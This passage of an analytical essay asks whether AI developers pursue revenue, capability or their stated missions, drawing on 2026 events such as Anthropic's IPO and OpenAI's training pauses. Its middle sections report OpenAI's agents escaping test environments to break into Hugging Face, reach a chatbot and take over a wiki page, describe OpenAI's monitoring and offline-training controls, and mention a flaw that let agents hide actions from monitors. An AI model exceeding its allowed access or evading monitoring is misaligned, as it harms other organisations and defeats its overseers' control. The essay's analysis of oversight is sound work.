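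Anthropic wrote the prospectus for investors, so it is not a neutral guide to these motives. Mowshowitz thinks the company tried to sound like a normal business and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Prospective shareholders and prospective employees might want to hear different accounts of the same refusal.

### What a real fall in revenue would show

OpenAI changed its product when it introduced ads, as predicted in the earlier table for a company that aims at revenue. But nothing suggests that it sacrificed research to do so, so the change doesn't distinguish a company aiming at revenue from one pursuing capability. Anthropic gave up business to keep its limits on use, which best fits its stated mission. A company interested only in survival might also have ignored the loss of one contract, but it would have tried harder to satisfy a government that could seriously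 damage it.

A sustained fall in revenue would force choices that neither company has yet had to make. The next table shows how a company with each of three candidate goals would be expected to make some of them. As before, these expectations are inferences from the goals.

| Choice after revenue falls | Revenue | Most capable model | Stated mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets scarce computing power | Paying customers | Training runs | Safety work and the most beneficial uses |
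| Free users who earn the company little | Tighter limits | Tighter limits, to free computing power for training | Access continues as far as the company can afford it |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | Spreads to paid plans if subscribers will tolerate it | Spreads if training needs the money | Stops short of anything that makes answers less trustworthy |
| Limits on military use | Dropped for a large enough contract | Dropped if the contract pays for training and researchers stay | Kept |

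The first row separates the three goals best. Tighter limits for free users would count against the mission but wouldn't distinguish revenue from capability.

If Anthropic's revenue fell, the most informative time to watch the company would be early in the downturn, before its commitments left it little choice about what to cut. It has committed to purchases and leases worth $895 billion, nearly all for computing. About half of this is due by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to only $68 billion a year. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes that some of the agreements are conditional, so Anthropic may end up owing less. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion in October 2026, and the company expected about $79 billion more from its listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic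 CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Even so, it could get into difficulty if its revenue merely stopped growing.

The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026. Amodei promised at the time that the company would not bend to "either business or political pressure". The founders can keep this promise if they want to, since they jointly hold a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The dispute with the Pentagon tested the political part of the promise while sales were soaring. Suppose that sales fell for a year and the Pentagon offered a much larger contract on its original terms. If Anthropic then agreed to allow mass surveillance, it would seem to have refused earlier because it could afford to. If it refused again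 and cut its training budget to make up the difference, neither revenue nor capability would explain its choice well.

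## What happens after a developer pauses for safety?

OpenAI paused some of its most important training twice between July and October 2026 because its AI agents had accessed the open internet without permission. Both times, it resumed training within weeks. Rivals can catch up during a pause, so pausing for safety might show what a developer is willing to give up.

Companies with quite different goals would behave similarly at first. One that wanted only the most capable model and one that put its mission first would both stop to repair a serious fault and start again afterward. They would differ in what they changed before resuming and in how sure they wanted to be that the repair had worked.

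### From the July incident to the release of Astra

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, some of its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the environment to contain them.

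OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from doing research that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon allowed some code to run under tighter controls, then decided project by project what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

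The slowdown had another cause besides the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has a level called Critical. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI judged that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached this level. The company paused parts of the work on Astra but said it would eventually release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

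The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customers' products continued, and OpenAI wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research". It is also unclear how much the pause delayed the largest run. In August, OpenAI called it a planned run that was on hold, but in September it wrote that it had "restarted" the run on August 28. OpenAI lost several weeks of work on the run if it was under way in July, but almost nothing if it wasn't due to start until late August.

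On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI had used more than 100,000 specialized AI chips to train it, in the company's largest training run so far. The release didn't depend on the runs that OpenAI had held back until late August, because those were for future versions of Astra.

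| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What continued or stayed on hold |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped much of the research use of its most advanced models after the Hugging Face incident; paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Other research and product work continued |
| August 7 | Judged that Astra might be Critical and began to monitor all its use with tools | Parts of the work on Astra were on hold |
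| August 18 | Announced the two-week pause | The largest run and many other projects were on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run | Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra | Only a group of testers had its advanced cybersecurity abilities |
| September 20 | Stopped a training run after a new incident, then paused other work on its most capable models | The model involved would get no further training |
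| October 1 | Resumed training its most advanced models | Live internet access stayed off |
| October 23 | Announced that it had resumed | Live internet access stayed off |

### The September pause

The new incident came 23 days after the restart. A research model was learning to find information on the web, using a stored copy of it, when it got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company stopped that run and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (*Inference* means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it.)

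Reports disagree about the date of the incident. NDTV, using a news agency's report, put it on September 2. OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, gives September 20, so the earlier date is probably a misprint. The difference matters because OpenAI released Astra on September 3. If the incident had happened the day before, OpenAI would have gone ahead with a major release and then waited weeks to pause. If the September 20 date is right, OpenAI paused within a week, by September 27 at the latest.

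OpenAI's response in September is more informative than its response in July because it followed a smaller incident. In July, a group of agents had broken into another company. The September incident involved one agent reaching a public chatbot, but OpenAI still stopped a wide range of work on its best models. This suggests that it had become less tolerant of such failures.

But the September incident was also a bigger threat to OpenAI's plans than the incident's size suggests. Before a training run, OpenAI prepares a *safety case*, an argument that the run is safe enough to go ahead. The safety case for this run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption, and other runs may have relied on the same internet restrictions. A company that cared only about capability might also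 have stopped those runs, since another break-in could have delayed its work by months.

OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had correctly penalized the model's behavior. A penalty in reinforcement learning comes after the act, so it makes the behavior less likely in future but can't prevent the first attempt. OpenAI therefore couldn't solve the problem by correcting the reward signal, as it had tried with sycophancy, and had to strengthen the restrictions around the model as well.

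A company gives up much more by abandoning its next flagship model than by abandoning an early experiment. Outsiders can't tell how much the company gave up in this case, because they don't know how good the model was or how much OpenAI had spent on it.

The pause on other work began between September 20 and September 27 and ended on October 1, so it lasted between four and 11 days. OpenAI's conditions for resuming were that it confirm it had closed the gap and that it do more *red-teaming*, which means trying to break into one's own systems to find weaknesses.

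### What changed on the way back

For the red-teaming, OpenAI used teams of agents powered by its most capable hacking models. After the Hugging Face incident, it had cut many of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. Business Standard reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service OpenAI had kept. The company then fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions.

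OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The models practice browsing and searching on stored web pages, and agents may communicate only with other agents OpenAI has approved. OpenAI has also set aside substantial computing power for continuous red-teaming, and uses the results to decide whether training can go ahead.

OpenAI had begun moving to offline training between July and September, before the September pause, though several news reports presented it as the outcome of that pause. The model that reached the chatbot was already supposed to be working offline, and in September OpenAI discovered that the change hadn't worked as well as it thought. It responded by making the same approach more thorough, although it could have returned to its old methods and relied on monitoring.

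It is uncertain how much of a burden offline training is for OpenAI. Shortly before the announcement, Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had criticized the flattering version of GPT-4o, discussed the more drastic step of cutting data centers off from the internet. He thought this would practically require research teams to work inside them, "in Iowa or somewhere around the world", according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*. He doubted the gain in security would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. An unnamed OpenAI security engineer had also complained that outsiders underestimate the difficulty, because training runs need many different tools and thousands of researchers keep changing the environments.

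Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports OpenAI's claim that live internet access isn't necessary for training or "most evaluation". If that is right, the company gave up some convenience but not much capability. If models that learn from stored pages turn out to be worse at using the real web, it gave up more than it expected. Whether OpenAI keeps the restriction after learning this would be better evidence of its priorities than its decision to introduce it.

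### The price of monitoring

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the uses of its models that it considered most dangerous. By August, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the work.

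This rule makes stopping the default. In April 2025, by contrast, testers' doubts hadn't been enough to stop the release of the flattering GPT-4o.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference because the model writes many responses. Suppose inference takes 60% of the compute in a training run and OpenAI monitors all of that inference. Monitoring then adds 12% to the compute the run uses (0.2 × 0.6).

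With a fixed supply of computing power, OpenAI would do about 11% less training (1 − 1/1.12), which over a year is like losing five to six weeks. If nearly all the computing power went to monitored inference, the loss would approach nine weeks. The two-week pause and the September pause together lasted less than four weeks.

This comparison is rough, since computing power isn't the only thing that limits research, and some runs were on hold for longer than the general pauses. But it suggests that the monitoring is a bigger sacrifice than either pause if OpenAI keeps it up for a year. Investigating the July incident cost little compared with both. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for it probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is at most about 0.1% of the $14 billion loss OpenAI had projected for 2026.

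A company that cared only about capability might also pay for some monitoring, because an agent that can attack other companies can presumably damage the systems it is training on. We would learn more from the monitoring OpenAI does beyond what it needs to protect itself. A future drop in the 20% figure would not necessarily mean that OpenAI had lost interest in safety, since it may find cheaper ways to detect the same behavior.

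OpenAI also changed Astra itself. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests that used tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another OpenAI test, based on the Hugging Face incident, a model could attack surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, and a test based on a past incident may not predict future ones.

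OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work and inconvenience customers more than it ultimately wants. That could reduce sales, although demand in the first weeks was so high that it hardly mattered. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power.

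### Who checked the repairs?

OpenAI decided for itself that it had met its conditions for resuming on October 1. The public had read about the pause in September but did not learn that it was over until October 23.

The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate the safety of AI systems, published the results of a trial review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

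The safety case that failed in September relied on monitoring to catch a model that got past the network restrictions, but the reviewers had found a way for agents to escape monitoring too. OpenAI says it changed its monitoring over the summer, which may have fixed the weakness by September, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

The reviewers' access had already caused a dispute. In a September 9 letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained, citing The New York Times, that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside review of the July incident and provided data from only one week. The letter also cited research suggesting that the agents' operation had been larger than OpenAI acknowledged. Around the same time, Fortune (2026) reported that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had failed to disclose the takeover.

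OpenAI later became more open, and by October 23 it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. We can't tell how many it would have told without pressure from the press and from a senator, who had pointed out that the break-ins might be a federal crime.

A company can sincerely want to fix a problem and still resist outside checks, for example to protect trade secrets or avoid lawsuits. But a company that mainly wanted to be sure its repairs had worked would have had a good reason to let METR and Redwood test them before it resumed. The tests would have delayed OpenAI by days or weeks, which a company in a hurry would want to avoid.

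### Promises to slow down

Sam Altman presented the August pause as keeping an old promise. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, he wrote that "We always said we would take action" if capabilities got ahead of safety. He thought the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but said OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". In September, OpenAI added that it would slow or stop work on any system it found it could not safeguard.

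These promises leave it to OpenAI to decide when a risk is unacceptable. The Preparedness Framework is supposed to make that decision less arbitrary by describing dangerous capabilities in advance. However, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework just as its models approached or reached the framework's critical thresholds. Much of the framework dated from 2023, so there were good reasons to revise it. The company says the new version will add safeguards during training, when the July and September incidents happened.

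Unlike Ashby's homeostat, OpenAI can change its own limits. One could test whether it has tightened or loosened them by comparing how hard it would have been to train and release a model such as Astra under the old framework and the new one. OpenAI has tightened its limits if the new framework requires more evidence of safety, and loosened them if a model that the old framework would have held back can now go ahead with no better safeguards.

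By September 11, Altman had also raised a possible voluntary pause by several developers together. Siddiqui, citing a Bloomberg report, writes that Altman discussed it at an OpenAI all-staff meeting, after employees had resigned and former researchers had issued public warnings. An agreement with competitors looked difficult. OpenAI next paused later that month, after an incident and not as part of an agreement.

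Support for a joint pause is weak evidence about a developer's goals. If everyone stops for the same length of time, a company that wants the best model keeps its position. It may even benefit if it is ahead when the pause begins, as OpenAI might have thought it was a week after releasing Astra. Such a company gives up more by pausing alone. OpenAI did so in the summer while Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

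Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorized actions on other organizations' systems. Anthropic began to limit its newer models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement of October 23, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI had been training offline since at least September, so it probably wasn't copying Anthropic. But Adler's worry about a company bearing the burden alone applies less if its closest rival accepts a similar restriction.

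### Is safety a cost or a limit?

The same events fit two descriptions, depending on what counts as the perturbation. If OpenAI's goal is capability, the incidents and the pauses were the perturbation, and resuming was the correction. If its goal is to keep its models under control, the incidents were the perturbation, and the pauses and new safeguards were the correction. OpenAI could also want capability under the second description, as long as safety is a constraint on how it pursues it.

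A simple calculation shows why a short pause can't settle the matter. Suppose a company that cares only about capability gains *g* from each week of training and would lose *L* if there were another incident. If *p* is the chance of an incident in a given week, the company should train whenever

p × L < g

In an invented example, a week of training is worth $100 million to a company and an incident would cost it $2 billion. If the company weighs the risk against the value of training, it should resume once *p*, the probability of an incident, is below 5%. If a rival then releases a better model and a week of training becomes worth $400 million, the company should resume as soon as *p* is below 20%. A company that treats safety as a constraint sets a limit on *p*, say 1%, and waits until it meets that limit, however much a week of training is worth.

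Suppose *p* jumps to 30% after an incident, and two weeks of repairs bring it down to 0.5%. The two companies will resume within days of each other, and an outsider who can't observe *p* won't be able to tell them apart. If the repairs stalled at 3% instead, the company that cares only about capability would go back to work, while the other would still be waiting months later. OpenAI's repairs didn't stall in this way, at least in OpenAI's judgment.

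Some of what OpenAI did fits the capability reading better. On August 28 it restarted its large run while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. A cautious company might have restarted the largest run last, although OpenAI had already done some smaller-scale training under the new controls, and the remaining small runs may have had weaker protections. It resumed in October before outside reviewers had verified its repairs. It also kept using AI to speed up its research. According to Fortune, in mid-August, while the large run was still on hold, AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in its research organization.

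OpenAI's decision to turn away new Pro subscribers also suggests that it prioritizes capability, though mainly over revenue. In early September it was short of computing power and had just restarted a very large training run. In principle, it could have delayed the run again and sold the computing power to customers paying $200 a month. But this may not have been technically possible, since a company can't always switch computing power quickly from training to serving customers.

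Other facts are easier to explain if safety is a constraint. When OpenAI moved its research into more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment work. That could also have been the quickest way to get everything else approved, but the company later accepted burdens in monitoring, red-teaming and offline training that last much longer than the pauses. In September, it stopped work widely over a fairly minor breach and gave up the model involved.

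OpenAI had also paused for safety at least once before. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for long periods. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. This case is useful because nobody outside the company was complaining, so the usual outside pressures were weaker. But the pause was a smaller sacrifice, because it interrupted employees' use of a model and not a major training run.

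OpenAI changed how it trains its models, at some expense, and tightened the arrangement when it failed. This makes it hard to argue that the company treated safety only as publicity. But it doesn't show how strict OpenAI's limit is, because the company has never had to choose in public between keeping the limit and keeping its place among the leading developers.

OpenAI's restriction on internet access may eventually force that choice. The company says it will train its most advanced models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but according to Engadget, it didn't explain what those safeguards would look like. Suppose a rival trains its agents on the live internet and they become much better than OpenAI's at shopping, booking travel and doing research online. If OpenAI then restored internet access without showing that its monitoring or its models had improved,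 it would appear to have kept the restriction only while doing so did little harm to its business. If it first let METR or Redwood test the new safeguards, and waited for the results while losing customers to its rival, that would be much better evidence that safety limits what it will do to stay ahead.

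## Is the return the company's doing or the market's?

The market may push a developer that falls behind to catch up, much as the sides of a bowl push a marble back to the bottom. Its customers threaten to leave, its investors ask when the next model is coming, and its researchers get offers from rivals. Even a chief executive with no great wish to lead the field might respond by spending whatever it took. The company would then pass the tests of persistence and plasticity mainly because of its surroundings.

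The cause of the return affects what we should expect next. If outside pressure brings the company back, it should stop returning when the pressure ends, and new leaders should make little difference. If its own organization brings it back, it should keep returning even after its competitors are gone, though new leaders or owners might stop it.

### Direction from outside

Daniel McShea thinks goal-directed systems are normally directed from outside. He holds that the ones we know share one structure, in which a small entity moves or changes inside a larger *field* that directs it. For the homing torpedo, the field is the sound of the target ship. A field has to be physical, larger than the entity, and stable for much longer than the entity's movements take. It can have gaps, and it can be just a boundary, like the wall of a balloon that keeps the gas inside as someone carries it across a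 room. McShea and his colleague Gunnar Babcock also count laws, customs and the forces of a national economy as fields, so the market for AI models would presumably qualify.

Babcock and McShea illustrate the theory with dung beetles in *Agency as Internal Control*. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung moves away from the pile in a straight line before other beetles can steal the ball, steering by polarized light from the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could still walk but could no longer find their way from the pile. Their eyes, nerves and legs were necessary but held no information about which way to go. A developer's sales reports and usage figures are similar, because they can only transmit what customers want.

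Nagel, by contrast, required the system's own parts to do the compensating, and relied on the independence condition to exclude the marble. McShea sees no principled way to draw that line, since a steam engine's governor also obeys the laws of nature, and he calls the marble slightly goal-directed. But they mostly address different questions, since Nagel is concerned with what makes the correction and McShea with where the information behind it comes from. When a developer retrains a model after losing customers, the company makes the correction and the market supplies the information.

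The answer also depends on which entity we want to explain, as McShea shows with the example of a captain and his ship. When we explain how the captain moves around on board, the field is the ship, which directs him much as it would direct a rat. When we explain how the whole ship, captain included, crosses the ocean, the field is the Earth's magnetism or the satellite signal he steers by. Similarly, a company's staff, contracts and budgets direct much of what its chief executive does, while the company as a whole moves within a market.

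If a field directs every goal-directed entity, then any company with goals has an outside source of direction, so Babcock and McShea ask how much of the guidance comes from inside. They compare a swimmer whom a rip current carries away from the shore with one who swims out to escape noisy children. Something external affects both, but the second swimmer goes because of her own wish for quiet. They call a system an agent to the extent that its guidance is internal. They also borrow a simple definition of control, on which A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B.

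That definition suggests checking whether a company's decisions change when the market shifts but its leaders stay, and when its leaders change but the market doesn't. A company that changes course only in the first case is more like the swimmer in the current.

### Can competition imitate a goal?

An industry can also look as if it aims at profit when none of its firms do. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might praise their foresight. If someone moved the gasoline to another road, the pattern of traffic would change even though no traveler had changed course.

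Alchian thought firms couldn't maximize profit in any useful sense, because each possible action has a range of outcomes, the ranges overlap, and nobody knows in advance which outcome will occur. The economy rewards the profit a firm actually makes, whatever the reason. A firm needs only to do better than its real competitors, and it may do so by luck.

Suppose 100 AI startups each choose a policy and never change it. Half put revenue first and half put research first. Funding then becomes scarce, and 40 of the first group survive but only 10 of the second. The share of startups that put revenue first has risen from 50% to 80%, although no company has changed its policy. To a researcher who studied the 50 survivors, the industry would seem to have turned to revenue under pressure.

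However, Alchian said his prediction concerned the whole set of firms and didn't require any particular firm to change. Selection therefore can't explain how Meta rebuilt its AI team after Llama 4, though it helps explain why Inflection is not among today's leading developers.

A long record of success doesn't prove purpose either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead, and after ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing. An AI company that has recovered from several setbacks might also have been lucky, and to judge whether it was, we would need to know how many companies started out.

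Alchian didn't deny that firms have purposes. He added imitation to his model, because managers who can't tell which action is best will often copy whatever seems to have worked for others. Imitation complicates any comparison of AI developers, because if four of them respond to a setback in the same way, three may have copied the first.

Later economists have found that markets select less reliably than Alchian's successors hoped. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) describe two ways a market could remove unprofitable firms. The firms could use up their retained earnings, or they could fail to raise money from investors. Neither process always favors the firms that try hardest to maximize profit. A firm that maximizes the dividends it expects to pay will limit its reserves, so a run of losses can eventually bankrupt it. And investors with mistaken expectations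 may keep funding a firm that doesn't maximize profit, in which case the firm's survival depends on theirs.

The second mechanism matters more for OpenAI, which has relied on investors to cover large losses. Such a company has to return to whatever investors will fund, which in recent years has included capable models and fast growth as well as income. If investors began to insist on profit, a developer might quickly start pursuing it, even if none of its staff had shown any interest in profit before.

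### Does a company have goals of its own?

So far, "the company" has meant something that can respond as a unit. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out three conditions that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think are necessary and jointly sufficient for being an agent. An agent must have states that represent how things are, such as beliefs, and states that motivate it, such as desires, and it must be able to process both and act on them. List and Pettit argue that groups, including commercial companies, can meet these conditions. An AI developer has forecasts, targets and a procedure for approving releases, so it seems to qualify.

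List and Pettit use a puzzle about voting in their best-known reply to the objection that the beliefs and desires really belong to the managers. Suppose three managers have agreed to release a model now only if its safeguards are adequate and a rival is about to release a similar one.

| Manager | Are the safeguards adequate? | Is a rival about to release? | Release now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
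| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for the release and a majority votes against it. To act consistently, the company needs a rule for such cases, and the rule may commit it to a view that most of its managers reject. If it decides by voting on the reasons, it will release the model even though two of the three managers are opposed.

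Cyert and March, whose theory of aspiration levels describes how companies respond to setbacks, were more skeptical about collective goals. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their remark that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They saw a firm as a coalition whose members never fully resolve their conflicts, and its chief executive as a political broker who holds the coalition together with "side payments." These may be money but are often policy commitments. Gibbons's example is a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor their fields. On this view, a company's targets are the terms of a bargain among its members and last as long as that bargain holds.

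A developer's safety commitments could be side payments of this kind. Researchers who care about safety agree to work on powerful models, and in return the company promises to test those models or to refuse certain customers. Anthropic's limits on military use may partly serve this purpose, since it needs to keep its staff.

The test is still useful under the coalition view. Even if no goal belongs to the company as a whole, the company may return to an end state because the members who want it are strong enough to restore it each time. But we should then expect the end state to change when the balance of power changes, and we have to look inside the company to find out who is restoring it.

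### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, and its duty was to the mission, not to investors. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

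Employees applied the strongest pressure. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Some were presumably loyal to him or thought the board had endangered their work. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board and no power to overrule it. Microsoft could offer jobs, though, and it announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new research team. It also made clear that their colleagues would be welcome. That made the employees' threat to leave much more credible, because they could go together and continue similar work.

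Other investors lobbied for Altman's return, and some considered suing. They had the least direct power, since OpenAI's structure put the nonprofit's board above them. But the share sale depended on their money, so they gave employees a reason to want the old leadership back.

Pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI brought Altman back. Without the employees' threat to resign, Microsoft could have hired Altman and OpenAI would have continued under someone else. The employees could still have resigned if Microsoft had not offered them jobs, but they would have needed new employers and a great deal of computing power. The boundary between the company and the market was too unclear that week to attribute his return to just one of them.

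Altman's return looks different if the board was the part of OpenAI meant to keep it on course for its mission. In that case, his dismissal was an attempted correction, and the employees and Microsoft overpowered the board. The employees complained in their letter that the board had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If their account is accurate, this was a rare case in which the mission, as the board understood it, and the firm's survival called for opposite decisions, and the outcome favored the firm's survival.

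The board may have misjudged the mission. It did not explain its reasons in detail at the time, and employees could sincerely have believed that OpenAI would do more good intact. A law firm later found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, but that his conduct did not require his removal. We can be more confident that in November 2023 the board's formal power to enforce the mission was weaker than the combined wishes of the staff and the largest investor.

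OpenAI's board removed Altman, the captain in McShea's example, and the company brought him back. This suggests that OpenAI's course depended on more than the board, which was legally in charge. It doesn't show that the course would have survived without Altman, since he was gone for less than a week.

### Ending nonprofit control, and then keeping it

OpenAI's structure had other disadvantages for investors. Its business arm, set up in 2019, capped what they could earn, and any profit above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn this arm into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors have to weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would receive shares but give up control. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could reduce its very large planned investment if OpenAI didn't complete a restructuring by the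 end of 2025.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended nonprofit control. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. It kept the rest of the plan. On October 28, 2025, it completed a recapitalization that turned the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%.

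Both versions of the plan gave investors shares with no limit on returns. OpenAI reached this end by a different route, which is fairly good evidence of plasticity toward raising capital. By contrast, the company had been willing to give up nonprofit control.

But capital can serve capability, survival and the mission, so we can't use the restructuring to tell these goals apart. It does show how much influence investors had before they owned ordinary shares, because their conditions set the deadline.

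The attorneys general secured other commitments besides the foundation's control of the board. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' earnings. A foundation committee can stop a model's release. OpenAI also agreed to notify Delaware's attorney general of major changes in its governance, and assured California's that it would stay in the state.

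These terms make the company's record harder to interpret. If the foundation's committee stops a profitable release, OpenAI will have done what a company devoted to its mission would do, but partly because two states insisted on it, which is the problem of mimickers. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the recapitalization took effect, so it was unclear how independent the foundation would be. The best evidence of devotion to the mission would be a decision to hold back a model when the company's managers disagreed and neither attorney general was pressing for it.

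Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs its rival xAI, also challenged the restructuring in court. He sued in 2024, accusing the company of betraying its founding purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while the case continued, and the case was still awaiting trial when OpenAI completed the recapitalization. Like the attorneys general's terms, any change a court imposed would be weak evidence about OpenAI's own goals. Musk's suit isn't a neutral defense of the mission, since a weaker OpenAI would help xAI.

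### Comparing developers with different owners

We can rarely tell from one company's history whether its organization or the market caused the return. It is more informative to compare developers that have different owners but face the same pressure. The market is the simpler explanation if they all return to the same state, but if they diverge, something about their own organization must matter.

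The inference from divergence is stronger than the inference from convergence. Developers might converge because they copy one another or because the same sort of person tends to found them, and we see only the ones that survived. Before drawing conclusions from divergence, though, we have to check that the pressure really was the same. McShea points out that a field can affect different entities differently. A neon sign outside a restaurant draws drivers to the restaurant and moths to the sign, while a coyote avoids both. Likewise, two developers may respond differently to a price war because one has far more cash, so the difference doesn't necessarily reflect their goals.

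AI developers also differ less in who owns them than their legal forms suggest. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta, Google and Anthropic, so these companies don't have to do what outside shareholders want. OpenAI, with its foundation, is the exception among the large American developers in the earlier cases.

| Pressure | Responses | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's stronger model | Meta, Google and OpenAI all released better models; what was left of Inflection turned to business customers | The field, for companies that could afford to respond |
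| Users or staff who might leave | OpenAI restored GPT-4o and, in 2023, Altman | Unclear without a similar case elsewhere |
| The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses | Anthropic kept two limits; Google and xAI reached agreements with the Pentagon | Organization, if the agreements contain no similar limits |
| AI agents that broke out of their restrictions | OpenAI paused training; OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted internet access | Unclear, since the incidents differed and one company may have influenced the other |

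The table suggests that the answer depends on the end state. Large developers return to the frontier whoever owns them, as we would expect if rivals and investors push them there. Their treatment of military customers seems to depend more on the company. This also fits the coalition view, if Anthropic's limits are part of its bargain with its staff.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, helps separate the influence of investors from that of the rest of the field. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, so in its first years it had no outside investors to satisfy. It let anyone download its main models and charged very little for using them. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that it said performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests.

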